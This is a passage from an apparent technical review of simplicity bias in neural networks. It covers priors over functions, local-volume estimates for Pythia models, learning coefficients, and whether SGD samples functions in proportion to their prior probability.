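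These results support the same conclusion as the seven-input ones, for inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They do not give an exponent, because a histogram of complexities shows only how the fall in probability compares with the growth in the number of functions, not how large either is. Mingard and colleagues also could not calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the image data, because the systems are too big. They argue from the similarity of the plots that the same principles apply.

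Researchers use tanh networks with large weights in experiments, but practitioners avoid them because they train and generalise badly. Widely used networks have already been selected for generalising well, so their exponents probably vary less than those of all possible designs.

### Which patterns a network favours

The Gaussian-process view also makes it possible to study the bias without sampling. Any function of d Boolean inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on a subset of the inputs. A parity flips whenever any one of its inputs flips, so parities of many inputs change more often as the inputs vary. A very wide random network gives each parity a random weight, and the variance of that weight depends only on how many inputs the parity uses. Simplicity bias means that this variance is larger for parities of few inputs.

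Yang (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, used this method to show that the simplicity bias is not universal. It more or less holds for ReLU networks, but in networks with S-shaped activation functions, such as tanh and the similar function erf, changing the weight variance and depth can make it arbitrarily weak. The outputs of a deep erf network with large weights are like white noise, with the same variance for every parity. Mingard and colleagues derived the same flat prior for infinitely deep tanh networks.

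Yang proved that, among parities of an even number of inputs, the variance never increases with the number of inputs, and that the same holds among parities of an odd number. Within each group, a random network of this type can therefore lose its preference for simple patterns but can't reverse it.

As the number of inputs d grows, the total variance of all parities of k inputs approaches a fixed share that depends on the architecture, and that share is divided among more parities. There are 21 pairs of inputs when d is 7 and 4,950 when d is 100, so each pair's variance falls by a factor of about 236, or 7.9 bits. Naming one pair out of 4,950 also takes 7.9 bits more than naming one out of 21, so in this sense the bias matches the increase in description length as inputs are added.

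The probability of a complete truth table can fall much faster. The probability that a perceptron copies its first input is 2.7% with three inputs, at most 1 in 24,000 with seven, and at most 2⁻⁵⁵ with twenty, even though specifying which of twenty inputs to copy takes only about 4 bits. Networks with hidden layers can compute the function in other ways, so their probabilities may fall more slowly, but the example shows that adding inputs can increase the slack of a function whose description barely changes.

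### Activation functions in larger models

Most of this work concerns small networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studies CLIP models, which are much larger and learn to match images with captions.

Teney and colleagues first found that simplicity bias comes largely from the architecture, and from the activation function in particular. The size of the weights in LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, also changes the bias. In a later study, Teney and colleagues learned new activation functions and found that different tasks benefit from different strengths of bias.

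Teney and colleagues measured complexity by following a straight line from one image to another and adding up the changes in the model's output. Chang and colleagues point out that a simple model with large outputs can therefore score as high as a complex one. For example, doubling every output doubles the score without changing any predicted label.

They tried the measure on a fine-tuned CLIP model built on ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, while gradually smoothing its activation function. The score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They then measured the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image features to its sensitivity to fine detail. This ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, which they interpret as a stronger simplicity bias. The choice of proxy can therefore determine whether an experiment finds an effect. Both measures describe trained models, so neither gives the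 probability of a function at random initialisation.

### Does the bias grow with the network?

Some researchers have reported that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity than smaller ones, others that they are less biased, and others that they are about equally biased. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "larger" to mean different things.

Depth alone can push the bias either way. Take two images whose inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and follow that correlation ρ through the layers of a very wide network without constant terms. The standard formulas for one layer are

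ReLU: ρ → [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

tanh with very large weights: ρ → (2/π) arcsin ρ

The probability that the two images get the same label is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, with the following results:

| Hidden layers | ReLU | tanh, very large weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 50.5% |

Each ReLU layer makes the images more alike, so deeper networks produce smoother functions. Tanh layers with large weights have the opposite effect, and after ten layers the labels are close to independent coin flips.

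The experiments match this pattern. In the early version of their paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a shallow convolutional network with one that had three convolutional layers. They drew 1,000 random sets of parameters for each and measured the critical sample ratio on 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The deeper network produced simple functions much more often. The shallow one produced complex functions more often than simple ones, which they note is still compatible with a simplicity bias, since complex functions are far more numerous. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper on perceptrons that the bias of infinitely wide ReLU networks towards truth tables with mostly 0s or mostly 1s gets steadily stronger with depth. The weaker bias in deep networks comes from tanh networks in the chaotic regime.

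Extra width seems to matter less. Mingard and colleagues compared small trained networks with a Gaussian-process calculation that represents infinite width, and found that the functions learned on the seven-input problem had very similar complexity. They conclude that size is not an important factor in why such networks generalise at all, though it may affect how well they generalise. The comparison keeps the function table at 128 bits, so it covers only parameters added to a network that can already compute every function of that size. It does not cover language models, where extra parameters make new functions possible.

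The evidence on depth from trained image models is mixed. Chang and colleagues say in one place that ResNet-101 has a stronger simplicity bias than the shallower ResNet-50, and in another that it has a weaker one. Fine-tuning may explain the inconsistency, because it reversed the order of the two models. The ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity, calculated from their averages, was 0.54 for ResNet-101 and 0.47 for ResNet-50 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on CIFAR10, it was 0.57 for ResNet-101 and 1.59 for ResNet-50.

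Hubinger's claim that larger networks are more simplicity-biased also applies to trained models, and "larger" refers to the total size of the model. Hubinger reasons that a larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, which weakens the preference for fast algorithms and so gives more relative weight to the preference for simple ones. With more algorithms to choose from, training can also find a simpler one that fits the data. Hubinger also argues more generally that, if Occam's razor is right, a learning method generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. Larger networks generalise better, so on this argument they must approximate such a prior more closely.

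Chang and colleagues found that a smoother activation function in ResNet-50 raised average accuracy on CIFAR10 and two shifted versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. The same change cut accuracy from 41% to 27% under one type of attack that makes tiny changes to the images. How well a model generalises depends on how well its bias matches the test, so better performance doesn't necessarily mean a stronger simplicity bias. Larger networks may also generalise better because of how they train. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias present at initialisation.

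Hubinger's point about slow algorithms can also be true without any change in the exponent. A short program that takes a million steps cannot run in a small feed-forward network, so its probability is zero there and becomes positive in a network large enough to run it. This reduces the slack of one simple function, but the ceiling may still fall at the same rate per bit.

Generalisation does suggest, more narrowly, that a has not dropped noticeably below c, the growth rate of the number of functions (1 in true bits). If a fell even slightly below c, a large network's prior would heavily favour complex functions, and training did not overcome such a prior in the σ_w = 8 networks. This inference assumes that large networks learn in the same way, and it fails if their training adds enough bias of its own to make up for a weaker prior. There is no matching evidence that a rises above 1 with scale,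 and Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger in any of the networks they tried.

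## Estimates for language models

No experiment described so far gives P(f) for a language model. Counting cannot work because two randomly drawn language models will practically never agree on every prompt, and the Gaussian-process calculation needs a short list of labeled inputs. Researchers have instead started from a trained model and measured how much of the parameter space around it contains models that behave in nearly the same way. They have done this for a language model with 31 million parameters. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they have estimated how fast this region shrinks as they require closer agreement with the trained model.

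### Measuring the space around a trained model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the prior probability of such a region its local volume. They call the trained weights the anchor. Another set of weights belongs to the region if the KL divergence between its predictions and the anchor's is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, and stays below it at every point on the straight line back to the anchor. KL divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to encode text with one model's predictions when the text follows the other's. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

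The estimator has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction until the divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions, average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

This gives ordinary volume, which can be infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every test image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the network's behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its density under the initialization distribution. The result is the probability that randomly initialized weights land in the region.

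### Why the estimate runs low

Raising distances to the power n magnifies small differences. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the boundary is 1% further away gives a volume 134,000 orders of magnitude larger. The average is therefore almost equal to the largest sample, which is usually still far too small.

This happens because these regions are long in some directions and thin in others. A random direction mixes them all, so it soon reaches the boundary along a thin direction. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid, with half of its 31 million axes of length 1 and the other half of length 10. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the lengths, which is 3.16, but a random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41. An estimate from sampled directions is therefore too small by a factor of 2.25 per parameter, or 11 million orders of magnitude in total. The average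 over all directions would be exactly right, but the missing volume comes from directions so rare that no feasible sample would include one.

Large overestimates are very unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the local volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They can therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound and, when two versions of the estimator disagree, trust the larger result.

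They use this to test a correction called preconditioning, which stretches the random directions towards the flat ones and then divides by a factor that keeps the average correct. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the stretching matched its axes, every sample would give the exact volume. Computing the curvature in every direction takes too much computation for a large model, so they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. On a network with 4,810 parameters, these averages worked about as well as the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The full matrix should have worked best but was barely better than no correction, and they have only a tentative explanation.

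### The 31-million-parameter model

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released together with checkpoints from throughout their training. For the 31-million-parameter version, Scherlis and Belrose measured divergence on 20 passages of text, or 10,926 tokens. They estimate the probability of drawing the trained model at random, to within 0.01 nats, as about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

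The local volume fell throughout training, rapidly at first and then in a smooth, roughly exponential decline. Estimates with preconditioning were modestly larger at every stage than those without it, and the two followed parallel trends.

In bits, the final estimate is 3.6 × 10⁸ × 3.32, or about 1.2 billion. That is 39 bits per parameter, more than it takes to write the parameters down. By comparison, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured how many bits of synthetic sequences transformers could store before they filled up, and found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter across such studies, taking the lower figure from work on synthetic facts.

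| Quantity | Bits per parameter | Total for 31 million parameters (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity for memorised data | 3.6 | 110 million |
| Weights written out at 16 bits each | 16 | 500 million |
| Local-volume estimate, −log₂ P | 39 | 1.2 billion |

The 16-bit weights, together with a short program to run them, completely describe the model's function, so K is at most about 500 million bits. If the function were at its ceiling with a = 1 and b near 0, its probability would be at least 2^(−500 million). The estimated probability is lower than this bound by a factor of 2^(700 million). Assuming that the function lies on the ceiling and dividing −log₂ P by K would give an exponent of at least 2.4, or about 11 if K were only as large as the storage capacity.

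### What the estimate leaves out

None of this contradicts the simplicity-bias bound, which is only an upper limit. The estimate is also not P(f) for the model's whole function, for several reasons, some of which matter much more than others.

The estimate covers only one region of parameter space. Reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves a network's function unchanged, so every trained model has many exact copies elsewhere. These copies have little effect on the estimate. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! orderings, or about 2^8,800, so six such layers would add only 53,000 bits to a total of 1.2 billion. Other regions might reach nearly the same predictions by different internal calculations, and nobody knows how much probability they hold.

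The estimator's downward error could be much larger. The error exceeds one bit per parameter even in the ellipsoid example above, where the axes differ only by a factor of ten. Scherlis and Belrose write that "it is still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth".

Distance from the starting distribution also lowers the probability, separately from how precisely the weights must be set. Under a normal distribution, the density z standard deviations from the centre is lower than at the centre by a factor of 2^(0.72z²). If the trained weights were typically five times as large as the initial ones, distance alone would lower the probability by about 18 bits per parameter. Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the effect of distance from the effect of precision, but they don't report the two parts for Pythia. If every 16-bit setting of the weights were equally likely,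 the lowest possible probability would be 2^(−500 million). The estimate can fall below this because a normal distribution makes settings far from the centre less likely.

The estimate also depends on the cutoff. When Scherlis and Belrose varied it, the local volume changed roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would if divergence rose with the square of distance in every direction. With n = 31 million, a tenfold change in the cutoff changes the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude, or 1.7 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 × 10⁸ therefore means little without its cutoff. However, no sensible cutoff would reduce 39 bits per parameter to 16, because that would require changing it by nearly 14 powers of ten.

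A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows that the estimator can miss almost all of the probability at a high cutoff. If the n/2 slope held up to 10 nats, the estimate there would still be about 1 in 10^(3.1 × 10⁸). But Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a newly initialised model gives them all roughly equal probability. Its divergence from the trained model is therefore at most ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, minus the trained model's own average uncertainty, which is several nats for a model this small. Nearly every random model would fall within 10 nats, so the true probability is close to 1. Almost all of that probability lies outside the straight-line region around the trained weights, or in directions that the sampling never finds. Scherlis and Belrose report that the preconditioned estimator starts to fail at such high cutoffs. This calculation does not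 show how much the estimator misses at 0.01 nats.

The slope may also come partly from the estimator. For example, if two parameters u and v have divergence (u + v)², they can cancel each other, so within a fixed square the region below a cutoff ε is a strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2). But the distance from the centre to the boundary along almost any random line is also proportional to ε^(1/2). The estimator squares this distance when there are two parameters, so a typical sample suggests an area proportional to ε. With two parameters, some samples would point along the strip and correct the error, but with 31 million, practically none would. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead that their slope comes from using KL divergence rather than training loss and from the initial distribution cutting off flat directions.

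### Poisoned and unpoisoned networks

Comparisons between similar networks are more trustworthy than absolute numbers, because the two estimates probably share much of their error. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks, each with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR10 photographs. They poisoned one by adding a training term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse.

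The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than the other network, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared both on test images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. For most of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the extra term held back its learning. Its volume fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison set also diverged sharply.

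Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same effect on MNIST and CIFAR10 with a similar estimator based on training loss. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the volume, except in a few CIFAR10 runs with little poisoning.

A network with a small volume can still generalise well. Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data, measuring every volume using the loss on the same small dataset. The networks trained on more data had smaller volumes and generalised far better. Local volume therefore seems to measure how much a network has learned, whether useful knowledge or memorised errors.

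Fan and colleagues found that, for image classification, the volume fell as a power of dataset size across three orders of magnitude. If the volume is proportional to N^(−k) for N examples, its negative logarithm grows as k log N. Statistical theory predicts a description length of the same form.

### Description length and the amount of data

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove the prediction for a sender who wants to transmit N data points to a receiver. Both know the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a code for one particular model, and then the data, compressed with that model's predictions. Urdshals and colleagues compare the total length with that of an ideal code based on the true distribution of the data. They prove that some two-part code has an expected excess of

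λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + O(1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, the rate at which the volume of near-equivalent parameters shrinks as the allowed error falls. The multiplicity m, a whole number, makes only a small correction.

The proof uses a finite grid of models, with every model the network can express within a small divergence ε of one on the grid. A grid model's code has length −log₂ of the share of parameter space that lies within ε of it, so models that occupy more of the space get shorter codes, just as functions with a high prior probability do. By singular learning theory, this share shrinks roughly as ε^λ. More data justifies a finer grid, and the best ε is proportional to 1/N, which gives a code length of roughly λ log N.

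If the data determine every one of a network's d parameters, λ is d/2. With a billion data points, each parameter then adds about 15 bits to the description length. A parameter with no effect adds nothing to λ. If the error rises with the fourth power of a parameter's distance from its best value, that parameter adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. For most networks, λ should therefore be well below d/2.

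The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. Words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest splitting text into chunks the length of the model's input window and treating each chunk as one data point. They add that the framework does not yet explain what a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

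The O(1) term stays fixed as N grows, but it can be large. If the slope is n/2, lowering the cutoff from 1 nat to 0.01 accounts for only 3.3 of the 39 bits per parameter in the Pythia estimate. The other 35 bits do not depend on the cutoff and total about 1.1 billion bits across the whole model. Even if much of that is estimator error, a formula that keeps only λ log N could leave out most of the description length.

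### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. Their main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of values. They searched for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and compared it with an estimate of λ for the same checkpoint. They also tried five other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

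| Method | Relation to estimated λ across training |
|---|---|
| Quantisation, with the range of values chosen to minimise loss | Linear over a large part of training (R² of 0.98 or more), after leaving out some checkpoints |
| Quantisation, with the range set by the largest weight | Models with higher λ need more values, but linear fits are worse |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as λ rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
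| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as λ rises |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Results too uneven to compare with λ |

The linear fits are less informative than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because a shared trend could produce much of the correlation. λ and the number of values needed both rise during training, and the number of values needed follows a similar curve when Urdshals and colleagues plot it against the training step instead of λ.

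The theory also makes a more specific prediction, which the measurements don't match in size. It gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

At a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives λ/d. This is at most half a bit per weight, but rounding each weight to one of even a few values takes more than one bit. The formula describes tolerances much smaller than 0.5. If the number of bits is linear in λ, the number of values must be exponential in λ. The fits instead show a linear relationship between the number of values and λ, although a line and an exponential would look much the same over a narrow range.

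A bigger problem is that the estimates of λ were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. With λ = 300 and a billion data points, λ log₂ N is about 9,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. The local-volume estimate for the 31-million-parameter Pythia model is about 130,000 times that size. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the known problems of their method and consider the estimates useful mainly for comparing checkpoints of one model.

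### Why the learning coefficient is hard to measure

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a follow-up, helps explain the low values. To estimate λ, researchers usually let the weights move randomly from their trained values, with one pull towards low loss and another back to the starting point, and average how far the loss rises. Ji and colleagues tested this on the billion-parameter Pythia model. Under standard settings, the weights ended up several times their typical size away from where they began, and none of 48 runs finished in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. A true λ cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative in almost every condition because the procedure had in effect trained the model on the test batch.

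A stronger pull towards the starting point does not solve the problem. When Ji and colleagues made it strong enough to keep the weights nearby, the loss had almost no influence on where they went, so the result reflected little besides the pull. Urdshals and colleagues used a pull more than 2,000 times weaker than the one Ji and colleagues needed. However, their version of the sampler adjusts its step size for each weight, so these findings may not carry over exactly.

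Ji and colleagues instead calculated the curvature directly. They studied how the model completes strings of nested brackets, and treated each of its 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks separately. For each component they computed

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, r is the width of the prior, and τ plays the role of the amount of data. A direction adds almost ½ when its curvature is large compared with 1/(τr²), and almost nothing when it is small. The sum is therefore about half the number of directions that the data constrain at that precision. If λ had a definite value at realistic amounts of data, the sum should level off as τ increases.

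The sum kept growing as τr² increased. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase multiplied it by about four. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, as many more weakly curved directions began to contribute. The curvatures are spread over many orders of magnitude without a gap, so there is no natural cutoff between the parameters that matter and those that do not.

The sum is the amount by which the description length rises for each unit increase in ln τ, so if the sum grows as τ^0.6, the description length does too. Under λ log N with a fixed λ, going from a billion data points to ten billion adds 11% to the description length. Under the measured growth, the same increase in data would multiply the length by about four. This extrapolation goes beyond what Ji and colleagues claim, and it rests on one model and one artificial task. The growth must also stop eventually,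 because the sum cannot exceed half the number of parameters.

The result also depends on the choice of inputs. Ji and colleagues compared a local estimate of this kind with the effect of deleting each component. At the end of training, the rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### A price that depends on the data

These measurements suggest a different form for the prior at large scale. The simplicity-bias bound comes from systems with discrete outputs, but a language model's outputs are probabilities, which vary continuously with the weights. P(f) therefore has a useful value only once we choose a tolerance. With a tolerance ε, singular learning theory gives

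−log₂ P ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) + constant

and the amount of data determines which tolerance matters.

The length of a function's shortest program doesn't depend on the tolerance, but −log₂ P does. Suppose a function has a 1,000-bit program and a learning coefficient λ of 500. Ignoring the constant, a million data points correspond to a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶ and give −log₂ P ≈ 10,000 bits, or 10 bits per bit of program. With 10¹² data points, the ratio is 20. Both satisfy the upper bound with a = 1, but the ratio grows with the amount of data, whereas small maps seem to have a constant exponent. On this account, the penalty for complexity depends on λ and the amount of data, and the relative odds of two goals in one model would also depend on the amount of data.

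The complexity penalty also affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner favors the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately NL + λ ln N, where N is the number of data points and L is the average loss per data point. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 100, an accurate one has λ = 200, and the crude one's loss is 0.001 nats higher per data point. The learner prefers the crude solution up to about 1.4 million data points and the accurate one beyond that, by a margin that grows with every further example. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions, and note that the theory for them is mature for Bayesian learning but not for SGD.

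*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly balances the bits needed to describe a model against the bits needed to describe the data given the model. It measures the model's bits by training a network on increasing amounts of data and adding up the bits needed to predict each new batch. In this sense, a function is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. This method can be applied to a real network without estimating λ, but the result depends on the training process as well as the architecture.

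These results don't rule out a link to program length. Bushnaq's error bound for networks includes a penalty based on the same kind of volume, and λ log N would be small for every simple function if short programs always occupied large volumes. But λ counts how many parameters a function constrains, and a short program can constrain many of them when a feed-forward network must repeat the same step in many layers. None of these experiments measured λ for functions whose shortest programs are known, so they cannot show how λ and program length are related.

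## Whether training follows the prior as data and models grow

The prior over functions describes networks with random weights, so an exponent measured on them matters for trained networks only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Suppose we draw random weights again and again and keep only the networks that classify a training set S perfectly. The share of the kept networks that compute a function f is its Bayesian posterior probability,

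P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. If two functions both fit, P(S) cancels and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If SGD found functions with these probabilities, odds calculated from the prior would carry over unchanged to trained networks.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives one reason why SGD might sample from the Bayesian posterior. SGD estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time, so its steps are noisy. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space, SGD would move like a particle jostled by heat. At the right temperature, such a particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Real gradient noise varies with the weights and is stronger in some directions than others, so the argument makes the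 claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the claim directly by training a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings as a function. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network.

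The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The two methods' probabilities for a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under either method. The average error on new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and that most of a network's inductive bias is present before training. They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

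The agreement covers only a small part of the range of probabilities. A million runs cannot measure probabilities much below 2⁻²⁰, while the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same exponential trend across the whole range. A factor of ten is also 3.3 bits, a noticeable part of a 20-bit difference between two functions.

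They also found that a network's error on one test image was nearly independent of its errors on the others. The probability of a whole labelling is then roughly a product of 100 separate error rates. Much of the match may therefore come from the two methods agreeing on how hard each image is, which is a weaker result than agreeing on 913 unrelated functions.

The closest match also used a slightly different posterior from the one above. The researchers trained networks to output numbers near +1 or −1 and compared them with a Gaussian process fitted to the same targets. The formula P(f)/P(S) applies only when the sole requirement is to fit the labels. For that case, Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the posterior, and the correlation was strong but looser. They suspect the approximation caused the difference.

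### Guessing weights at random

The Gaussian process assumes infinite width, so other researchers tested finite networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review a dispute that began with a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues, who proposed that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. Under this volume hypothesis, SGD would find good solutions mainly because there are more of them.

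The simplest test is to guess weights at random until a network fits the training set, then compare it with one trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein did this in 2024 for two-class problems with up to 32 training examples, and the guessed networks generalised worse. They also found that widening the network improved the results of SGD but not of guessing. They attribute Chiang and colleagues' earlier success with guessing to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation.

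Guessing networks at random until one fits the training data is not feasible much beyond 32 examples. A network that labelled images independently at random would fit 600 examples from ten classes about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. Simplicity bias makes a fit far more likely, but still too unlikely to find by guessing.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with molecular dynamics, a technique from physics that can explore very rare states. They estimated how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, the largest volume at low training loss had performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, but in one example the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

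### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the unfavourable result came from tiny training sets and the favourable one from larger sets, so they studied sizes in between. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with accuracy A on the training images and Q on new ones.

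The Wang–Landau algorithm does this with a random walk. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, which would take the network from accuracies (A, Q) to (A′, Q′). It accepts the move with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

using its current estimate of g. A rare combination therefore attracts the walk and a common one repels it. Each visit also multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which discourages a return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly in the right proportions. The algorithm then replaces f with its square root and continues, until f is almost exactly 1. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

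Pakman and colleagues then found the test accuracy shared by the largest number of perfectly fitting networks, which is where a random guess would almost certainly land. They compared it with the accuracy of networks of the same design trained by gradient descent on the full training set. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden layer:

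| Images and network | 30 examples: random / trained (%) | 300 examples: random / trained (%) | 600 examples: random / trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
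| Fashion-MNIST clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

The advantage of training fell from 21–30 percentage points at 30 examples to 5–14 points at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

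Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 examples. For SGD with small batches, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases. Measured as a ratio of errors, however, training's advantage grew on the digits. Random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 examples, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6.

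Doubling the width barely changed the gap. With 600 examples, the wider network had a smaller gap than the base network on digits and a larger one on clothing. These experiments therefore give some evidence about the effect of more data but almost none about the effect of larger models.

A narrower gap in accuracy also doesn't mean that SGD follows the prior more closely in bits. Pakman and colleagues found that the curve of log g against test accuracy became more sharply peaked as the training set grew. Near its peak Q*, such a curve looks like

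log g ≈ constant − κ(Q − Q*)² / 2

where κ measures the sharpness. If the gap halves while κ quadruples, the trained networks remain exactly as improbable as before. The published curves cannot settle this for the larger gaps, because each covers a band of test accuracies only about ten points wide. The trained base network on 600 digits lies 13.5 points above the peak, outside the band. Nobody therefore knows from these calculations how many bits separate it from a typical random solution.

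The results at 600 examples are compatible with the earlier match between SGD and the Gaussian process at 10,000 examples, where the advantage of training had disappeared. But the experiments differ in the number of classes, the width of the networks and the kind of weights, so their results don't form a single curve. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

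### Which features a network learns

If training worked like Bayesian sampling, a network would give up a crude rule for an accurate one once it had enough data, as in the free-energy example. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their ideal learner picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that result from the model's errors. A complex rule overtakes a simple one when

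N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The images contained two other clues. The colour was correlated with the answer and easy to learn, but unreliable. The watermark, taken from a set of random patterns, was highly predictive, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use it.

To estimate L for each clue, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had shuffled everything else. They used the estimates to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch from one clue to another. They then trained new networks on the full data at many dataset sizes, and measured reliance on a clue by how much accuracy dropped when they shuffled that clue in the test images.

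As the data grew, networks switched from using colour to using digit shape in one set of experiments, and from digit shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched earlier when the colour signal was noisier and later when the set of watermarks was larger. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues think this is because a network can use both clues at once, while each of their candidate models uses only one.

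The result is good evidence that a fixed penalty plus a penalty per example can predict which rule a network learns. It is weaker evidence that training follows the prior, because L depends on training, so any bias SGD adds would affect both the prediction and the result. The experiment does not test whether L equals −log₂ P(f) at random initialisation, or whether it rises in proportion to Kolmogorov complexity.

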